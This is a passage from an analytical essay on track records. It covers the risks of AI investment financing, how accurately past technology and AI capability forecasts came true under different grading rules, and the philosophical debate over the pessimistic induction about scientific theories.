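The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, says AI investment has supported global growth but describes its financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank's estimate that the largest cloud companies now have more than $4 trillion of debts and off-balance-sheet commitments. These could come under strain if investors came to expect less revenue from AI. The debts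 and commitments are better evidence of how much damage a crash would do than of whether one is coming. The Bank also judged that share prices were still high by some measures despite recent falls, and that they depended heavily on technology companies earning the profits expected from AI, according to the Hong Kong outlet 信報財經新聞 in *英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險* (2026).

### When the technology succeeds and its investors lose

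People on both sides of the argument about AI tend to conflate the claim that AI will transform the economy with the claim that AI shares are worth their price. The counts of booms and crashes are relevant only to the second claim.

Railways transformed Britain, but British railway shares lost more than half their value between 1845 and 1850. The Nasdaq index fell 78 percent between March 2000 and October 2002, even though the internet went on to change commerce. Cisco made much of the equipment that the internet ran on, and its shares did not regain their 2000 peak until December 2025. Goetzmann finds the same pattern as early as the bubble of 1720, when investors bet on Atlantic trade, marine insurance and the publicly traded company. Those investors had identified important innovations, and their only mistake may have been paying too much for them.

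Investors can lose money on a technology that succeeds. Suppose a share price makes sense only if a company's profits grow tenfold, but they grow fivefold. The shares are then worth about half what investors paid. Shareholders can also lose because competition passes most of the benefit on to customers, or because the companies that finally profit did not exist during the boom. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey Sees AI Aiding UK Activity* (2026) reports that Bailey, speaking in Zurich in November, credited AI investment with helping the British economy but warned that investors may be paying for gains that come late or never.

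A crash in AI shares would be weak evidence against the claim that AI is transformative, because shares in transformative technologies have crashed before. Economists have argued that technologies which spread fast and have very uncertain prospects are especially prone to bubbles. By the same reasoning, AI's capabilities don't prove that the shares are cheap. People who bought Cisco shares in March 2000 were right about the internet, but they waited about 25 years to get their money back.

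## Technology forecasts and how often they came true

The investors who bought Cisco in 2000 had at least forecast the technology correctly. Several people have checked how often old technology forecasts came true, and their answers differ widely. Much of the difference comes from which forecasts they collected and how they graded them, though some forecasters were also more skilled than others.

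### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 the military strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Richard Albright had eight experts grade each forecast. The grades were 1 for a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 for a good one that had come true, 3 for "not yet", 4 for wrong, and 5 for "What were they thinking?" About 45 of the 100 forecasts had an average grade of 2 or lower, which Albright counted as accurate.

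That threshold is strict enough that a forecast failed if seven judges gave it a 2 and the eighth gave it a 3, which averages 2.125.

About 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communication were accurate, but no more than half were accurate in any of the other eight fields, which included health, defence and aerospace. The judges gave their best grades to the forecasts of cheap worldwide communication and widespread use of computers in business, and some of their worst to the forecasts of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

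It is hard to say whether 45 percent is good, because nobody in 1967 asked other experts how likely they thought the same innovations were (Muehlhauser, 2016, *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*). But the result can be compared with Kahn and Wiener's own confidence. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates. Their second list had 25 "less likely" innovations, which they treated as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, or a probability between 17 and 83 percent. They must therefore have put the first hundred above 83 percent.

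Kahn and Wiener were badly overconfident, but their record is a weak reason to dismiss the next confident list of forecasts. A forecast that starts at a probability of 45 percent needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2 to reach even odds, and a forecast about computing starts at 4 to 1 in favour.

Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, though nothing in their data explained why. It may be because the number of transistors on a chip doubled so regularly for decades. Of the nine attributes they tested, only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect. Forecasts were more accurate if they used quantitative rather than qualitative methods or covered shorter horizons. Methods that relied on experts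 produced the most forecasts that eventually came true, while quantitative methods predicted the timing best.

Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were as likely to date an event too late as too early. But a delay can be measured exactly only after an invention arrives, so this result may leave out the inventions furthest behind schedule.

Military forecasters have one of the best records. In the 1990s several writers predicted what equipment armies would have by 2020. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, had experts grade the accuracy of each forecast, and the average was 0.76. This is an average grade, not the share of forecasts that came true, so forecasts that were each about three-quarters right would produce the same average. Weapons also take so long to develop that some of the equipment due in 2020 was probably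 already planned when the forecasters wrote.

### Science fiction writers and professional futurists

Holden Karnofsky has argued that AI could make this the most important century in history. A common reply is that people are hopeless at predicting the far future. In 2022, he asked the research firm Arb to test that claim. He wanted forecasters who had thought about technology but weren't famous for having been right, so he chose the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein.

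Arb collected 475 files of books, essays and interviews, covering about a third of the non-fiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and searched them for predictions. Contractors helped score the hundreds it found. Arb also rated how difficult the predictions were, from things already generally known to forecasts with no trend to go on. Karnofsky looked only at predictions for at least 30 years ahead. Asimov and Clarke got about half of theirs right, and Heinlein about 35 percent.

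Karnofsky was impressed by Asimov, whose correct predictions were often detailed and far from obvious. He thought Heinlein's record was bad. One of the predictions Heinlein got credit for was that there would be no time travel, and he predicted both that people would have conquered the common cold and that they would still be looking for a cure. Overall, Karnofsky called the record "fine". He argued that even if forecasts of transformative AI are only about as good as Asimov's, they are right often enough to take seriously.

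That seems a reasonable reply to people who dismiss all long-range forecasts. It gives less support to any particular forecast about AI, because someone who gets half of all predictions right may do much worse on the boldest ones.

The programmer Dan Luu found much lower accuracy in the same year. Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded those whose predictions had come due. The inventor Ray Kurzweil scored 7 percent. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3 percent on roughly the first half of a 1997 book, and the business writer Patrick Dixon scored 10 percent. Buckminster Fuller, the designer who popularised the geodesic dome, got none right, though Luu found only a few predictions to grade.

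### How one list can score 86 percent or 7

The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, an admirer of Kurzweil, wrote that 115 of Kurzweil's 147 predictions had come true and that another 12 were off by only a year or two. Counting both groups as successes gives a rate of 86 percent. Luu graded the list Diamandis cited and put the rate at 7 percent.

Sampling error can't explain that difference, since both men judged the same predictions. The grading rules matter most when predictions are vague or late. Suppose a book makes 100 predictions. Thirty are so vague that a generous grader would count them all as correct, 20 came true on time, 20 came true late and 30 were wrong. A grader who accepts vague and late predictions gives the book 70 percent. A grader who excludes the vague ones and counts the late ones as wrong gives it 20 out of 70, or 29 percent.

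Luu left out predictions that nothing could have refuted, such as Kaku's frequent statements that something "may" happen. John Naisbitt's *Megatrends* was mostly too vague to score, although Luu thought its general picture of the future was better than most. Albright included vague forecasts, and his judges disagreed most over items such as new techniques for keeping fit.

A forecaster's success rate can depend heavily on how half-right predictions are counted. State of AI Report (2026), an annual review whose writers publicly grade their own forecasts for the year ahead, lists 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses since 2018. The success rate is 48 percent if partial hits count as misses and 57 percent if they get half credit. For the forecasts made in 2025, the two methods give 20 and 45 percent. Many of the misses were right but too early. In 2018 the writers predicted that access to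 Asian chip makers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China, and a year later they marked this as a miss. By 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls.

A forecaster can also get a high score by choosing easy questions. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100 percent in Luu's assessment, mainly by betting against other people's rash predictions. The futurists Luu assessed had the opposite incentive, because few people become famous as futurists by predicting that things will stay much the same.

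Technology forecasts don't have a single base rate. Someone who wants to use one of these figures against a new forecast has to check that the old forecasts were about equally bold, and that they were graded on the question he wants answered about the new one. An investor who needs a product within five years should count late arrivals as failures, but a government preparing for a dangerous technology should probably count them as successes, since it will have to deal with the technology whenever it comes.

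### What separated the better forecasters

Luu also compared methods and found that the poor forecasters usually applied one or two big ideas, such as accelerating growth or the importance of quantum physics, to subjects they knew only superficially. They rarely reviewed their mistakes, and many picked out a few past successes to promote their next predictions.

In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would be rising by more than a year every year within a decade. By Luu's figures, it was rising by about 0.2 years a year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and more slowly where people already lived longest. By 2016 Kurzweil had pushed the date back 18 years, to 2029, so it was further away than when he made the first forecast.

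The better forecasters knew their field in depth and learned from their errors. Luu's examples include the software engineer Steve Yegge, who got about half of his predictions right, and the early leaders of Microsoft, who gave dates too vague to score but were remarkably accurate about the general picture. This comparison is less reliable than the futurists' scores because Luu picked the good forecasters from memory, after every futurist on the independent list had done badly, and people remember forecasters who were right.

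An outsider can check, at least roughly, whether a forecaster knows the field, so that knowledge can serve as evidence, unlike a feeling of being special. But the founders of AI made forecasts that proved wrong despite their expertise.

### Machines within twenty years

The phrase "artificial intelligence" comes from a 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. The proposal rested on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence could be described so precisely that a machine could simulate it. The linguist Emily Bender argues that the name was marketing from the beginning, because it helped tie together varied research projects and appeal to funders (Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*).

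In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written one of the first AI programs, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, who had helped organise the 1956 Dartmouth workshop on AI, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

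None of these predictions came true on time. A program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s, in 1996, and a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997. If the Robbins conjecture counts as an important theorem, Simon and Newell predicted both events correctly but expected them about 30 years too early. Simon's larger prediction missed its deadline by much more.

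The best-known count of such dates is by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who in 2012 collected 95 predictions of when AI would match people. More than a third of the forecasters put it 15 to 25 years after the time of writing. Experts' dates looked much like those of non-experts, and like those of earlier forecasters whose deadlines had already passed. (Some forecasters used estimates of the brain's computing power, and others little more than intuition.)

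If forecasters choose much the same interval whatever the state of the technology, an expert's date is little evidence of when the technology will arrive (its likelihood ratio is close to 1) and deserves little weight. But this is a poor reason to expect that the technology will never arrive, or even that it won't arrive soon. A forecast made in 2012 with the popular interval of 15 to 25 years comes due between 2027 and 2037, and the failure of earlier forecasts ruled out only the earlier dates. Similar promises about driverless cars had the same weakness.

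### The stall that was about to begin

Predictions that AI is about to stop improving have not always failed. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a harsh review of the field for the British government's science funders, and funding fell. In 1984 Minsky and the AI researcher Roger Schank warned that inflated hopes would lead to an "AI winter". The market for specialised AI computers collapsed three years later.

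Since neural networks took over AI in the 2010s, predictions that progress would stall have had a poor record. In March 2022 the psychologist Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, a year before OpenAI released GPT-4, which was much more capable than its predecessors. In November 2024 several news outlets reported that the leading companies were gaining less from training larger models on more text. GPT-5 disappointed many people when it was released in August 2025, and more such predictions followed.

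The 2024 reports may well have been right about that method, but it was a mistake to conclude that progress as a whole would slow. Rutherford made the same mistake when he went from doubting accelerators to doubting every possible source of atomic energy. Companies were already training "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* later compared progress on four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration on three, driven by reasoning models. Marcus can fairly reply that his complaint was largely about reliability, and that models still make things up. "A wall" is also vague, as the futurists' predictions were, so two honest graders could disagree about whether the forecast came true.

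People who expected a sudden jump were wrong as well. They usually measure progress with the *time horizon* devised by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reports having seen reasonable arguments that models might reach eight hours by August 2025. The models fell well short. Horizons were doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with a long-run average of about 210 days, so progress was faster than usual, but there was no large jump.

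In early 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on LessWrong, forecast that growth in time horizons would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once companies could no longer raise their spending on one kind of training so quickly. The slowdown had not come by November, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which is also about tenfold growth a year.

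### What forecasters expected of AI in 2022

The most careful test of AI forecasts so far comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Its 169 participants were either experts on dangers such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war, or *superforecasters*, who had outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests and much practice in using base rates. When the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. Four of those 38 were about how well AI would do on particular tests. The table shows the probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

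| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

One unlikely event is weak evidence against a forecaster, since events given a 10 percent chance should happen one time in ten. Four unlikely events are stronger evidence, but these four weren't independent, because the same improvements in language models lay behind all of them. If they had been independent, all four would happen together only about once in 32,000 tries under the superforecasters' probabilities, and once in 500 under the experts'. Treated as a single surprise, they favour the experts' view of AI over the superforecasters'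 with a likelihood ratio of about 2.5, though both groups forecast poorly.

In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, commissioned 111 questions about AI on the forecasting site Metaculus. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, looked at the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023 and found that these forecasters had also underestimated progress on benchmarks. A reader commenting in 2022 on *AI forecasting one year in* was surprised that Metaculus's forecast date for an AI winning gold at the mathematical olympiad had hardly moved, and hoped that mathematics would last as a profession for at least another decade.

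Base rates can still be useful when a technology changes quickly. Across all 38 tournament questions, individual forecasters could not beat two mechanical rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal but still did not beat the trend rule. Both rules are base rates of a sort, but the first assumes that the level something has reached will stay the same, and the second that its rate of change will. The first rule misses every new achievement in a field such as AI, because "no computer has ever done this" is true of each one until it happens.

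The rule of extending a trend has limits, because Kurzweil's forecasts went wrong by following it. The tournament's version extended a measured quantity by a few years, whereas Kurzweil used the growth of computing power to predict lifespans and the economy decades ahead.

### Which stretch of the past to extend

A forecaster who extends a trend still has to choose how much of the past to measure it over. For example, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports forecasts made between 20 April and 11 May in the institute's regular survey of experts and superforecasters. Respondents predicted how long a task a model would be able to complete with 80 percent success by the end of the year, a stricter standard than METR's usual 50 percent. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected 3.4 hours and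 the median superforecaster 3.5.

Those forecasts imply a doubling about every seven months, which is almost exactly the long-run average of 210 days but much slower than the pace of 2025. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so the panel's forecast for December had almost come true in under three weeks.

Relying only on the latest result can be just as misleading. In January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast that AI models would reach a 50 percent time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 by year's end, and Cotra raised that slightly because progress might have sped up. In February a new model reached about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026),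 published on 5 March, Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours instead.

By November, Kinniment and colleagues found that public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours. The January forecast now looks much better than its correction, although the comparison is rough because the tasks were new and harder than the old ones. The February estimate had a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks that long. Karnofsky's formula for noisy estimates implies that such an uncertain result should have moved the forecast only a little.

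The same survey asked about artificial general intelligence, which it defined as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Together, the experts' figures imply a chance of roughly 40 percent by 2050.

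The panel has already forecast at least one milestone too late, though these dates may prove right. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2040, or about 4 percentage points a year if spread evenly. In September 2026, as Live Science reported, OpenAI's agents solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. The panel has also been raising its estimates of AI's importance by 2040. On a ten-point scale, superforecasters who answered twice, nine months apart, moved from 7.5 to 7.9, about twice as far as the experts.

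### What a time horizon leaves out

Time horizons measure AI ability only roughly. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the LessWrong writer ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long each task takes people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a model's horizon could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

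Most of the tasks also have answers that a computer can check. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, but on the coding and optimisation tasks they usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

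In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam thinks that this difference makes the popular extrapolations useless as a guide to real work. He compared them with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their internal research tasks. One extrapolation implied that by September the best models could do 26.7-hour tasks with 80 percent success. From the companies' data, Naam estimated about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, which are 133 and 177 times shorter.

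Part of that gap comes from the extrapolation. METR's own November figure of 27 hours is for 50 percent success, and the horizon at 80 percent must be shorter. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. If more than a fifth were, no model could reach 80 percent. But these corrections would have to be very large to close a gap of more than a hundredfold. There is good reason to extend METR's trend when forecasting test scores, but the share of a researcher's job that AI takes over will probably rise more slowly.

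### Green hydrogen and olympiad gold

The same forecasters who underestimated progress in AI were too optimistic about green technology, so the tournament does not show that technology in general moves faster than forecasters expect. In 2024 hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 320,000 from superforecasters and 600,000 from experts.

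The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. They may have understood something about AI that the superforecasters missed, but people who simply expect more progress in whatever they study would have produced the same pattern. Over all the questions that had been settled, the two groups were about equally accurate.

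People who foresaw AI's progress cannot claim on that basis that their views on its dangers are more reliable. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the settled questions with the probabilities they gave for catastrophes by 2100, and the correlations were all close to zero.

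## Whether past errors in science count against present theories

A scientific theory is harder to check than a dated forecast, because it can pass its tests for a century and still be wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists explained much about light by assuming that an invisible substance, the ether, filled all of space, but physicists now think the ether doesn't exist. The *pessimistic induction* is the argument that many successful theories have turned out to be wrong, so today's successful theories probably will too. Philosophers have debated it for more than forty years, and most of their replies also apply to other records of failure.

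### Laudan's argument

The argument is directed against *scientific realism*, the view that successful scientific theories are probably at least approximately true. Realists usually defend it with the *no-miracles argument*: as the philosopher Hilary Putnam put it, the success of science would otherwise be a miracle. Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, treated this as a claim about history and tested it. The core of the argument is:

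1. A theory is not even approximately true if the main things it describes do not exist.
2. Many past theories were successful, meaning that they explained a wide range of facts and made predictions that came true.
3. As far as we can now tell, the main things that many of these theories described do not exist.
4. So many successful theories were not even approximately true.
5. So a theory's success is not a good reason to believe that it is approximately true.

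Laudan listed twelve such theories and thought that the list could go on almost indefinitely:

- **Astronomy and motion:** the crystalline spheres that carried the planets, and circular inertia.
- **Medicine and biology:** the four humours, vital forces, and spontaneous generation.
- **Geology:** catastrophism, which included Noah's flood.
- **Chemistry and heat:** phlogiston, a substance that burning things gave off; caloric, a fluid that made things hot; and the vibratory theory of heat.
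- **Electricity and light:** the effluvia of static electricity, the electromagnetic ether, and the optical ether.

Premise 2 is doubtful for much of the list. Laudan counted a theory as successful if it had worked well, a standard loose enough to include the humours. Realists reply that they meant only mature sciences. That excludes many of the twelve but not the ethers, since Putnam himself had said that physics is mature if any science is. The optical ether is the hardest case for realists. Augustin Fresnel's theory, in which light was a wave in the ether, implied that the shadow of a round disc has a bright spot at its centre, a surprising prediction that proved correct.

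Laudan also wrote that for every highly successful past theory whose main entities we still believe in, one could find half a dozen whose entities we don't believe in. Later philosophers turned this into a probability of six in seven. But Laudan introduced the ratio with "I daresay" and hadn't counted any theories, so it is no better founded than Templeton's one in five.

Saatsi (2005), in *On the Pessimistic Induction and Two Fallacies*, points out that step 5 would hold even if every present theory were true. It removes a reason for believing them but does not show that they are false. The stronger conclusion, that any given present theory is probably false, also requires the premises that present theories are like past ones in every respect that realists treat as a sign of truth, and that there is no other sign. *Two Wrongs Make One Right* (2025) states the argument in this stronger form,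 which is also the subject of most of the replies.

### The theories nobody thought of

In 2006 the philosopher Kyle Stanford proposed a version of the argument about scientists rather than theories. Scientists often accept a theory because they have ruled out every rival they can think of, but this works only if they have thought of the true theory. Stanford argued that they have repeatedly failed to think of the theory that later won, even though the evidence they already had also supported it. His main examples come from the study of heredity, where Charles Darwin, Francis Galton and August Weismann each missed possibilities that later biologists took up. Norton (2026), in *Small-r realism*, quotes Stanford's description of the missing rivals as "ordinary theoretical alternatives of the garden variety scientific sort".

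Suppose scientists know of three theories, give each a 30 percent chance of being true, and reserve 10 percent for a theory nobody has thought of. An experiment then rules out two of the three, and its result fits the third theory and the unknown one equally well. The third theory now has a 75 percent chance. If the scientists had reserved 40 percent for the unknown theory and given each known theory 20 percent, the same experiment would have raised the third theory's chance to only 33 percent. Because the result fits both remaining theories equally well, it raises their probabilities by the same factor.

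According to Norton, Elay Shech looked for something common to scientists of all periods and fields that would make them all miss alternative theories. Shech found no such thing, since their methods, circumstances and kinds of explanation differ too much. This is a good objection to assigning all of science a single failure rate, but it counts equally against a single success rate. Stanford's argument is stronger within one field, where scientists may keep missing alternatives for the same reason.

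### When a good test passes mostly false theories

Lewis (2001), in *Why the pessimistic induction is a fallacy*, argued that the induction fails even if Laudan's history is right. Suppose that 95 percent of true theories are successful and only 10 percent of false ones are, so that success is a good test of truth. What it tells us about a successful theory still depends on how common true theories are. Here are the results for 2,000 theories:

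| | 5% of theories true | 50% of theories true |
|---|---|---|
| True and successful | 95 of 100 | 950 of 1,000 |
| False and successful | 190 of 1,900 | 100 of 1,000 |
| Share of successful theories that are false | 67% | 9.5% |

In both columns, a true theory is 9.5 times as likely to succeed as a false one, and only the prior odds differ. Success could be this good a test and still leave Laudan's six false successful theories for every true one, if only about one past theory in 58 was true. So a realist can say that Laudan's list shows only that true theories used to be rare.

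Saatsi doubts that anyone could fill in such a table. The second row needs a count of all false theories, successful or not, and it is unclear whether to count only the proposals of eminent scientists or everything in the journals. Saatsi also objects that Lewis gives no reason why true theories should have become common. Lewis's reply helps a present-day realist only if we have moved from the left column to the right one, which a chemist who believed in phlogiston could also have assumed.

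Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, apply the criticism to both sides. The no-miracles argument also ignores how common true theories are, so it can't show that a successful theory is probably true. The pessimists are like someone who pours half the balls from one urn into another and then draws only from the second. They can infer what is in the first urn only if the mix is the same in both, and the dispute is about whether past and present theories have the same mix of true and false ones. Magnus and Callender recommend giving up arguments about science as a whole and arguing about particular things instead. Physicists came to accept atoms because of experiments such as Jean Perrin's in 1908, without anyone arguing that most theories about atoms turn out to be true.

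*The ‘No Miracles Argument’ Does Not Commit The Base Rate Fallacy* (2019) replies that realists defend only well-established theories. Narrowing the class this way is sensible, but the ether theory was also well established before it was abandoned.

Others have tried to work out the missing base rate. In *How to estimate the success chance of a scientific theory*, Nyström (2025) defends a method that Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann published in 2018. The method starts from the share of tested theories in a field that succeed. Suppose that share is 40 percent, and at most 10 percent of false theories succeed. Successful false theories then make up at most 10 percent of all the tested theories, so the remaining successful theories, at least 30 percent of the total, must be true.

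The philosopher Florian Boge had objected that the success of earlier theories in a field need not carry over to a new one. If some weather forecasters in ancient Greece did fairly well, for example, that is little reason to trust a new one whose methods we don't know. Nyström argues that such doubts do not make the inference invalid. A bigger difficulty is the assumption that 10 percent of false theories succeed, because Laudan's list puts that rate in question. If 40 percent of false theories succeed, a field with a 40 percent success rate might contain no true theories. Dyck (2023), in *On No-Miracles and the Base-Rate Fallacy*, thinks any purely probabilistic version of the no-miracles argument is unlikely to succeed.

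### Most science is recent

In *How the growth of science ends theory change*, Fahrbach (2009) argues that Laudan's examples are too old to be a fair sample. The yearly number of journal articles has doubled every 15 to 20 years for three centuries, and the number of scientists has grown about as fast. By Fahrbach's estimate, scientists have done at least 95 percent of all their work since 1915 and at least 80 percent since 1950. They had given up every theory on Laudan's list by the time they had done the first 5 percent of that work. Since then, their best theories, including evolution, the periodic table and the existence of past ice ages, have hardly changed.

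Fahrbach calculates what would happen if theories were still replaced at the old rate per published article. Theories of light changed at least four times between 1600 and 1915, while scientists in all fields published about 3 million articles. They now publish more than 6 million a year, so at the same rate there would be a scientific revolution every other month.

This defence has gaps. Until the 1960s, successful geological theories held that the continents do not move sideways, a more recent failure that Laudan discusses two pages after his famous list. Fahrbach can tolerate one or two such cases. A more serious problem is that the list of stable theories leaves out fundamental physics, the field that produced the ethers, which Fahrbach says needs special treatment. The list also includes the claim that bacteria or viruses cause infectious diseases. Read strictly, that is false, since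 a parasite causes malaria and misfolded proteins cause a few rare brain diseases.

Wray (2018), in *Pessimism, Optimism, and the Exponential Growth of Science*, says that those who make the argument tacitly claim a privileged position. If scientific work doubles every 20 years, then at any date more than 80 percent of it was done in the previous 50 years. A physicist in 1900 could have said this about the years since 1850 and added that the ether theory had survived them all, but physicists began to abandon it within a few years.

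Fahrbach's best answer is that the amount of scientific work matters as well as the share. On the same assumption, scientists had done about 40 times as much work by 2009 as by 1900, so a theory that survived had passed many more tests. If a successful theory has Laudan's odds of 1 to 6, a second independent test as good as the one in the table raises its probability to 61 percent, and a third to 94 percent.

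But most new tests are not independent of the old ones. Every chemical reaction in which no element appears or vanishes is a test of the periodic table, but the millionth adds very little evidence. Newton's theory of gravity passed two centuries of tests on planets, moons and tides, yet it could not fully account for the orbit of Mercury. A record of passed tests is the strongest evidence when the tests covered new conditions, and Fahrbach's count of articles doesn't measure whether they did.

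### Drawing theories at random

Moti Mizrahi tried to replace hand-picked cases with random ones. In 2013 Mizrahi drew 40 theories and 40 laws from reference works, of which scientists had abandoned 6 theories and 5 laws. For *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories*, Mizrahi then searched two Oxford dictionaries of chemistry and physics and a companion to the history of science, and drew 40 of the 1,046 entries found. Scientists still accepted 32 of the things described, were debating 5 and had abandoned 3 (ether, absolute space and epigenesis).

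The entries were drawn at random, but from sources that favoured current science. A modern dictionary of chemistry explains the words that chemists use now, so it gives far more space to isotopes than to forgotten substances. Many of the 40 entries, such as "ion pair" and "excitation energy", are also much narrower than the theories on Laudan's list. In another test, Mizrahi took 50 search results from physics articles published since 1983 and found 42 things that physicists currently accept, compared with Laudan's 12 abandoned theories. That comparison means little, because Laudan stopped at 12 for convenience and physicists mostly write about things they believe in.

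A deeper problem with counting accepted theories as survivors is that it assumes scientists won't abandon them, which is the question at issue. It would be better to draw theories at random from a textbook of 1880 and count how many of them scientists still accept. That sample would be fair, like the complete lists of market booms.

Looking at all the theories accepted at a single time would avoid what the philosopher Marc Lange called the turnover fallacy. Suppose a company's board of ten has had 240 changes of membership in ten years. A new member might expect most of the board to be gone soon, but all the changes may have been in one seat, while the other nine members stayed throughout. Likewise, a long list of abandoned theories could come from a few unstable subjects. Lange said that pessimists need to show that at most past moments, most of the theories then accepted were false. Saatsi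 replies that Laudan's own argument escapes this objection because it makes no prediction about replacement, though the objection still applies to arguments that predict today's theories will be replaced.

Norton gives an example of an inference that is very reliable even though it always fails in the end. An American aged 20 can expect to live another 20,319 days. Someone who concludes every morning that this day will not be the last will, on average, be right 20,318 times and wrong once. The comparison with science is limited, because a theory that turns out to be false was false all along, whereas the person's earlier conclusions were true.

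### What survived of the failed theories

Many realists now defend only the parts of a successful theory that produced its correct predictions. They say that these parts of past theories have survived, and that only parts the predictions didn't need were lost. Physicists still use Fresnel's equations for the reflection of light, although they no longer derive them from an ether. In 1824 Sadi Carnot worked out the limits on the efficiency of heat engines while treating heat as caloric, and the main result still stands.

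Recent versions of this reply claim even less. According to *Cosmology as Representation* (2026), later theories inherit a set of constraints, such as distance relations and stable statistical patterns, and realists should believe in those instead. *Empirical structure physicalism and realism, Hempel's dilemma, and an optimistic meta-induction* (2025) argues that when physicists have learned to detect a difference between two regions of space and time, their successors have kept that ability, and that future physicists will too. This is plausible, but many opponents of realism could accept it, because it doesn't specify what the instruments are detecting.

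The pessimists' main answer is that realists choose the surviving parts with hindsight. Laudan recalls that James Clerk Maxwell thought the ether better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in physics. Maxwell might well have named the ether as the safest part of his theory, yet physicists later dropped it. Norton adds that it seems impossible to identify the indispensable parts when a theory is new, and that it can be hard even in retrospect, as with Carnot's theory of heat.

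Laudan also denies that new theories generally contain the old ones as special cases. Physicists can derive some of Newton's laws from relativity by considering low speeds, but not the density of the ether, because relativity has no ether.

Science has at least two track records. Scientists have kept most of their successful predictions and equations, but they have been much less reliable about what the world is made of. An engineer can therefore rely on Newton's laws to design a bridge, but someone who wants to know what gravity is has to worry about past errors.

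Alfred Wegener argued in 1912 that the continents move, but he could not explain convincingly what moved them, and most geologists rejected the theory for decades. His conclusion was right even though the mechanism he proposed was wrong. Someone who cites an old failure against a new claim therefore has to show that the new claim depends on the part that failed.

### "Our methods are better now"

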